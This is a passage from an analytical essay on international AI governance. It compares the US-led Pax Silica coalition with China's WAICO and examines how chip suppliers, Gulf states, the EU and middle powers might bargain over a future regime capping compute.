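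The Pax Silica coalition leans against limits on compute. In June, 35 signatories endorsed a separate statement favouring innovation-friendly regulation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the coalition, said governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity. A state that joined because it agreed with him might be among the last to accept a compute cap.

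### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a treaty organisation based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African members.

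Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By November there were 38 signatories, all of which EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls founding members. China had just become the first of them to approve the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

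WAICO's main functions are to align technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a communications body of post-Soviet states. Members hope for more, and at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Ethiopia's government gave a vaguer reason, that membership reflected its commitment to AI and digital transformation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

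A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They contrast clubs whose members must share certain values, such as the Global Partnership on AI, with bodies open to any sovereign state. Clubs accept a smaller membership so that their members can agree on more, while open bodies attract more states but have to ask less of them.

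They also scored each text's emphasis by adding the weight it gives to sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting the weight it gives to rights and safety. For example, a text that gave full weight to each of the first three and half weight to each of the other two would score 3 − 1 = 2. WAICO scores +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. The researchers chose these categories in advance and did not test whether other people would assign the same scores, so the numbers are a rough guide at best.

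Pax Silica was not among their cases, and it doesn't fit the contrast well. Democratic values don't explain why Qatar and Kazakhstan are members. The United States chooses members based on what they contribute to the supply chain and whether it trusts them, and the coalition has little to do with rights or the dangers of advanced models.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Began | Declaration in December 2025 | Agreement signed in July 2026 |
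| Members | 20 to 24 countries and the EU by mid-2026 | 29 at first, later 38 |
| Who can join | States the US treats as trusted partners | Any sovereign state, in the proposed design |
| What it offers | Technology, investment and supply-chain cooperation | Shared standards, open-source tools and training |
| Limits on training runs | None | None among its stated aims |

The entry rules also affect how soon a state needs to decide. If WAICO remains open to everyone, a government can wait to see whether the organisation achieves anything and still join later. Washington can stop issuing invitations at any time, so a state that wants to be a trusted partner has more reason to hurry.

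Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. The first prediction looks right, and the overlap seems small, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both. But neither membership list is good evidence of how a government would respond to a binding regime. A state gives up very little by signing either text, and it can have many reasons to sign, such as wanting chips or not wanting to offend its largest trading partner.

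### Suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have something the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, Japanese companies supply other equipment and chemicals to chip factories, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used in AI chips.

Japan and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration at the first meeting and the stricter text in November. The Netherlands sent a delegation to the first meeting but did not sign. It was on The National's list of members by June, yet it was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco. Krasner's argument implies that a country controlling an essential part of the supply chain would delay like this, because it can bargain first. But Japan and South Korea also have leverage and did not wait. They rely on American troops for defence against nearby rivals, which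 probably gave them more reason to sign quickly. The Dutch delay may also have had a more routine cause, such as slow procedure in The Hague.

Joining Pax Silica does not settle who decides where a supplier may sell, which is the question that matters most to suppliers. The Netherlands and Japan joined American controls on chipmaking equipment before the coalition existed. The United States can also restrict some of ASML's sales on its own authority because the company's machines contain American parts.

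A strict regime would take away much more of that control. Under the MIRI draft, ASML would need Beijing's consent to sell a machine to a factory in South Korea. The Dutch government would have the most leverage just before it signed, because the regime could hardly control chip production without Dutch cooperation. It could then ask for a council seat or a veto over changes to the export rules. If it asked after signing, it would be negotiating with two governments that already controlled its exports.

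Holding out too long is also risky, because the leverage lasts only while nobody else can make the machines, and China has strong reasons to develop its own.

### The Gulf states

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates can pay for enormous data centres but cannot make the advanced chips for them. Both signed the Pax Silica declaration in the second week of January 2026. Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed it, said in The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026) that his country expected trusted partners to get faster American approval for their investments, "seats on the table", and technology that many countries do not have, though "in a very structured way".

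Washington controls the structure of a US-led regime. In July, a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the United States had relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict. If the headline is right about the reason, the UAE got better access for something unrelated to AI safety, and a future administration could tighten the curbs over an equally unrelated quarrel.

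American rules also affect what a host can do with chips it already has. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's November rule covers chips in third countries' data centres. A Gulf data centre that complies therefore loses potential Chinese customers. As it installs more American hardware and its engineers learn the accompanying software, a Chinese alternative becomes more expensive to adopt. Gruber's reluctant members joined because exclusion would hurt them. A buyer with one good supplier is in a similar position, although the Emirati minister did not sound at all reluctant.

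For the Gulf states, joining early brings chips now, while demand for them is high. They could limit the harm from a later breach by insisting on deliveries instead of promises and keeping some capacity that runs on other suppliers' chips.

### The European Union

The EU has a market that American developers want and a law that already applies to their models. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, and it presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU that Schwab and colleagues surveyed legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

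The law's reach outside Europe is disputed. In one view Schwab and colleagues discuss, a company can train a single model for the whole world and prepare extra documents only for its European customers, so the law changes only the paperwork. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code would follow it everywhere because building a separate version for Europe would cost too much. If the second view is right, the EU already has some of the influence over American training that it might otherwise seek by joining a regime, so it can wait longer to join.

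The EU, Germany and Greece joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026. The European Commission signed for the whole EU, so countries such as France are covered without being listed. This may explain part of the disagreement over how many countries have joined. No EU member state or EU institution signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

In October, China invited the Commission to join WAICO too, and the Commission told national experts about the offer, according to unnamed sources cited by the Brussels publication Rapporteur. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), which relays Rapporteur's account, adds that no EU country had joined. The invitation gives the EU slightly more bargaining power with Washington if American officials think the EU might accept. They have little reason to think so now, since the EU would be joining Russia and Iran.

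An American-led regime could also ask the EU to replace parts of its own law with common rules. If the EU agreed, it could not easily restore those parts once its companies and trading partners had stopped following them. Having its rules recognised within the regime would be safer for the EU, even if this made the negotiation longer.

### States courted by both sides

India did not attend the first Pax Silica meeting. In January 2026 the American ambassador announced that India would get an invitation the following month, and by June it was a member. It then signed the San Francisco Declaration, although it also belongs to BRICS, which includes China and Russia and has its own statement on governing AI.

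This looks very different from India's refusal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required India to give up a weapon that China could keep. Pax Silica requires no comparable concession and offers technology and investment. A regime that stopped Indian companies from training large models while exempting models that American and Chinese companies already had would look much more like the treaty, and India's signature in San Francisco does not suggest that it would accept such a regime.

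Kazakhstan has gone further in dealing with both sides. It appears on The National's list of Pax Silica members and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, but it did not sign in San Francisco. It therefore took part in the American coalition while membership meant general support for supply-chain cooperation, but stayed out of a text that mentioned hostile actors, which is a sensible position for a country that borders Russia and China.

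Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO as founders, and neither was on the June list of Pax Silica members. They could still use their WAICO membership to ask the United States for better terms. But a threat to buy Chinese technology instead is believable only if Chinese companies have enough chips to sell, and China's shortage of computing power makes that doubtful for the next few years.

China has also invited the United States to join WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made the call shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. If each side ever shut out the other's members, states such as Kazakhstan would have to choose between them, and would want to have collected their benefits already.

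### What middle powers have put into law

A government can join a regime much faster than it can implement one. To implement one, it needs officials who can find large training runs, laws that require developers to report them, and someone with the power to stop the runs. Schwab and colleagues checked twenty jurisdictions for parts of this, including rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and the reporting of serious incidents.

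Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in three or more of these areas. Eleven have at least one in every area, but only five have more than one in each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The prohibitions address uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they address the systems' capabilities.

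Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models in these jurisdictions have the power to act on what they find. Four in five of the institutions responsible for AI received their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue, so they mostly supervise the same businesses as before, such as companies that buy and use a model. Incident reports go through channels designed for other purposes. If a hospital's AI system fails, a regulator may hear about it but has no authority over the foreign company that trained the model.

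The missing laws matter less for a compute cap, because a country with no large training runs could mostly comply by doing nothing. Hardware would take more work. The MIRI draft's low limit on undeclared clusters would mean registering ordinary company and university computers, and few of these institutions were designed to register them.

Some countries are moving faster on AI regulation than their place in the AI economy would suggest. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. A country that has trained competent inspectors before the first serious offer to join the regime would have something to contribute and a better case for a role in its technical body.

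### Benefits promised to early members

Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a bargain for countries that do not develop frontier AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other members, and work together to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision.

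The bargain relies on the allies' control of the chip supply, which also puts the recipient country's supply at risk. A finished AI chip needs Dutch machines, Japanese materials, Korean memory and American designs. Any of these suppliers could disrupt deliveries to a member that displeased it, and no single supplier could restore them. Unless the member can buy elsewhere, having more allies behind the promise of chips therefore makes it easier to break.

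How quickly a cut-off would affect a member depends on what it had received. A developer can end access to a model running in its own data centre within minutes. Chips on the member's territory keep working, but they fall behind each new generation, and the supplier can withhold spare parts and updates. With hardware-enabled guarantees of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe, a leader that held the keys to a chip's security processor might also be able to block a partner's work from abroad. A state that accepted such chips should ask for shared control of the keys.

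Benefit-sharing can also mean money. Suppose the leader promises a country 1 unit a year for ten years, and each year, starting with the first, there is a 15 per cent chance that a new government ends the payments permanently. The country would then receive about 4.6 units on average instead of 10, so it should prefer 5 units paid on the day it signs. A leader that intended to pay all 10 would also find the 5 cheaper, so its willingness to pay upfront is a useful test of its intentions.

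Nuclear fuel offers a partial model for making a promise of supply harder to withdraw. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member whose supply has been cut off for non-commercial reasons. An AI regime could place a large data centre under similar international ownership, for members whose supplier had cut off their access. Unlike stored uranium, the data centre's chips would need replacing every few years, so the promise would still depend on suppliers providing new ones.

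A US-led partnership could also offer allies influence instead of technology. The partners might share research and security work and expect Washington to consult them before important decisions, but they would have no vote. Plan A's observers would be in a similar position. Small allies might gladly accept this if they have almost no influence now, and an American government could agree to it more easily than to a council that might outvote it.

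Consultation is the easiest of these benefits to withdraw, since Washington would only have to stop listening. The partner would then have to rely on the leverage it had kept outside the partnership, such as ASML's machines or a site that American companies needed. By contrast, the United States could not cancel the votes of Intelsat's early members, and it had to reopen the terms by a set date. An ally could ask for something between the two, such as a vote on the few decisions that affect it most, including how the partnership treats chips on its territory.

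American officials understand that dependence can be used for control. In remarks at the Hudson Institute, Helberg warned that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash" and said that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that he told Congress the defining question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". A foreign minister could reasonably ask whether a new partner would share that control or depend on those who have it.

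### Brokerage between Washington and Beijing

Middle powers might do more by helping Washington and Beijing reach an agreement than by bargaining for themselves. The two governments each suspect the other's inspectors of spying, so technicians from a third country could check declared data centres and report only whether each site complied. A third country could also hold the deposit of American chips that Patell and Guest suggest, or host joint tests that neither power wanted on its own soil. Middle powers could pay for better verification technology too, which in Gan's model would make a pause last longer no matter who invented it.

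Schwab and colleagues think middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but can build the machinery needed to operate such treaties. They point out that these states have already influenced AI summits and the international network of institutes that evaluate models. Others they cite expect such voluntary practices to gradually become standards that companies treat much like regulation.

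Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues set out to test, is much less hopeful. He argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as essential. He thinks countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption while capturing few of its gains, so their position will weaken. He believes they should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. Researchers at Chatham House, whom the survey also cites, think meaningful coordination is blocked as long as private companies hold the important information and the great powers refuse binding commitments. They expect it to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

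Leicht is probably right that no middle power could persuade the United States to accept a cap it did not want. A broker cannot make the two powers want a deal. Australia found this in 1946, when its compromise on the Baruch Plan led the Soviet Union to abstain instead of using its veto but changed nothing else. The two powers also talk directly, so they hardly need anyone to carry messages. The case for a broker is stronger once both want limits but cannot agree on whose inspectors to trust.

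A broker would also need to be acceptable to both sides. Singapore and the UAE have the money and technical skill to host inspections, but Beijing may not consider them neutral because they signed a promise in San Francisco to help protect American-led supply chains from hostile actors. Kazakhstan is involved in both organisations but has much less experience with frontier AI. Switzerland might be easier for both sides to accept because it was not on the June list of Pax Silica members or any published list of WAICO's first signatories.

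Countries that want a say in an agreement's text have a reason to join the negotiations early, even if they put off signing. Of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention, five were Latin American and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee responsible for the convention in 2025, when it was already open for signature and they could no longer change the text.
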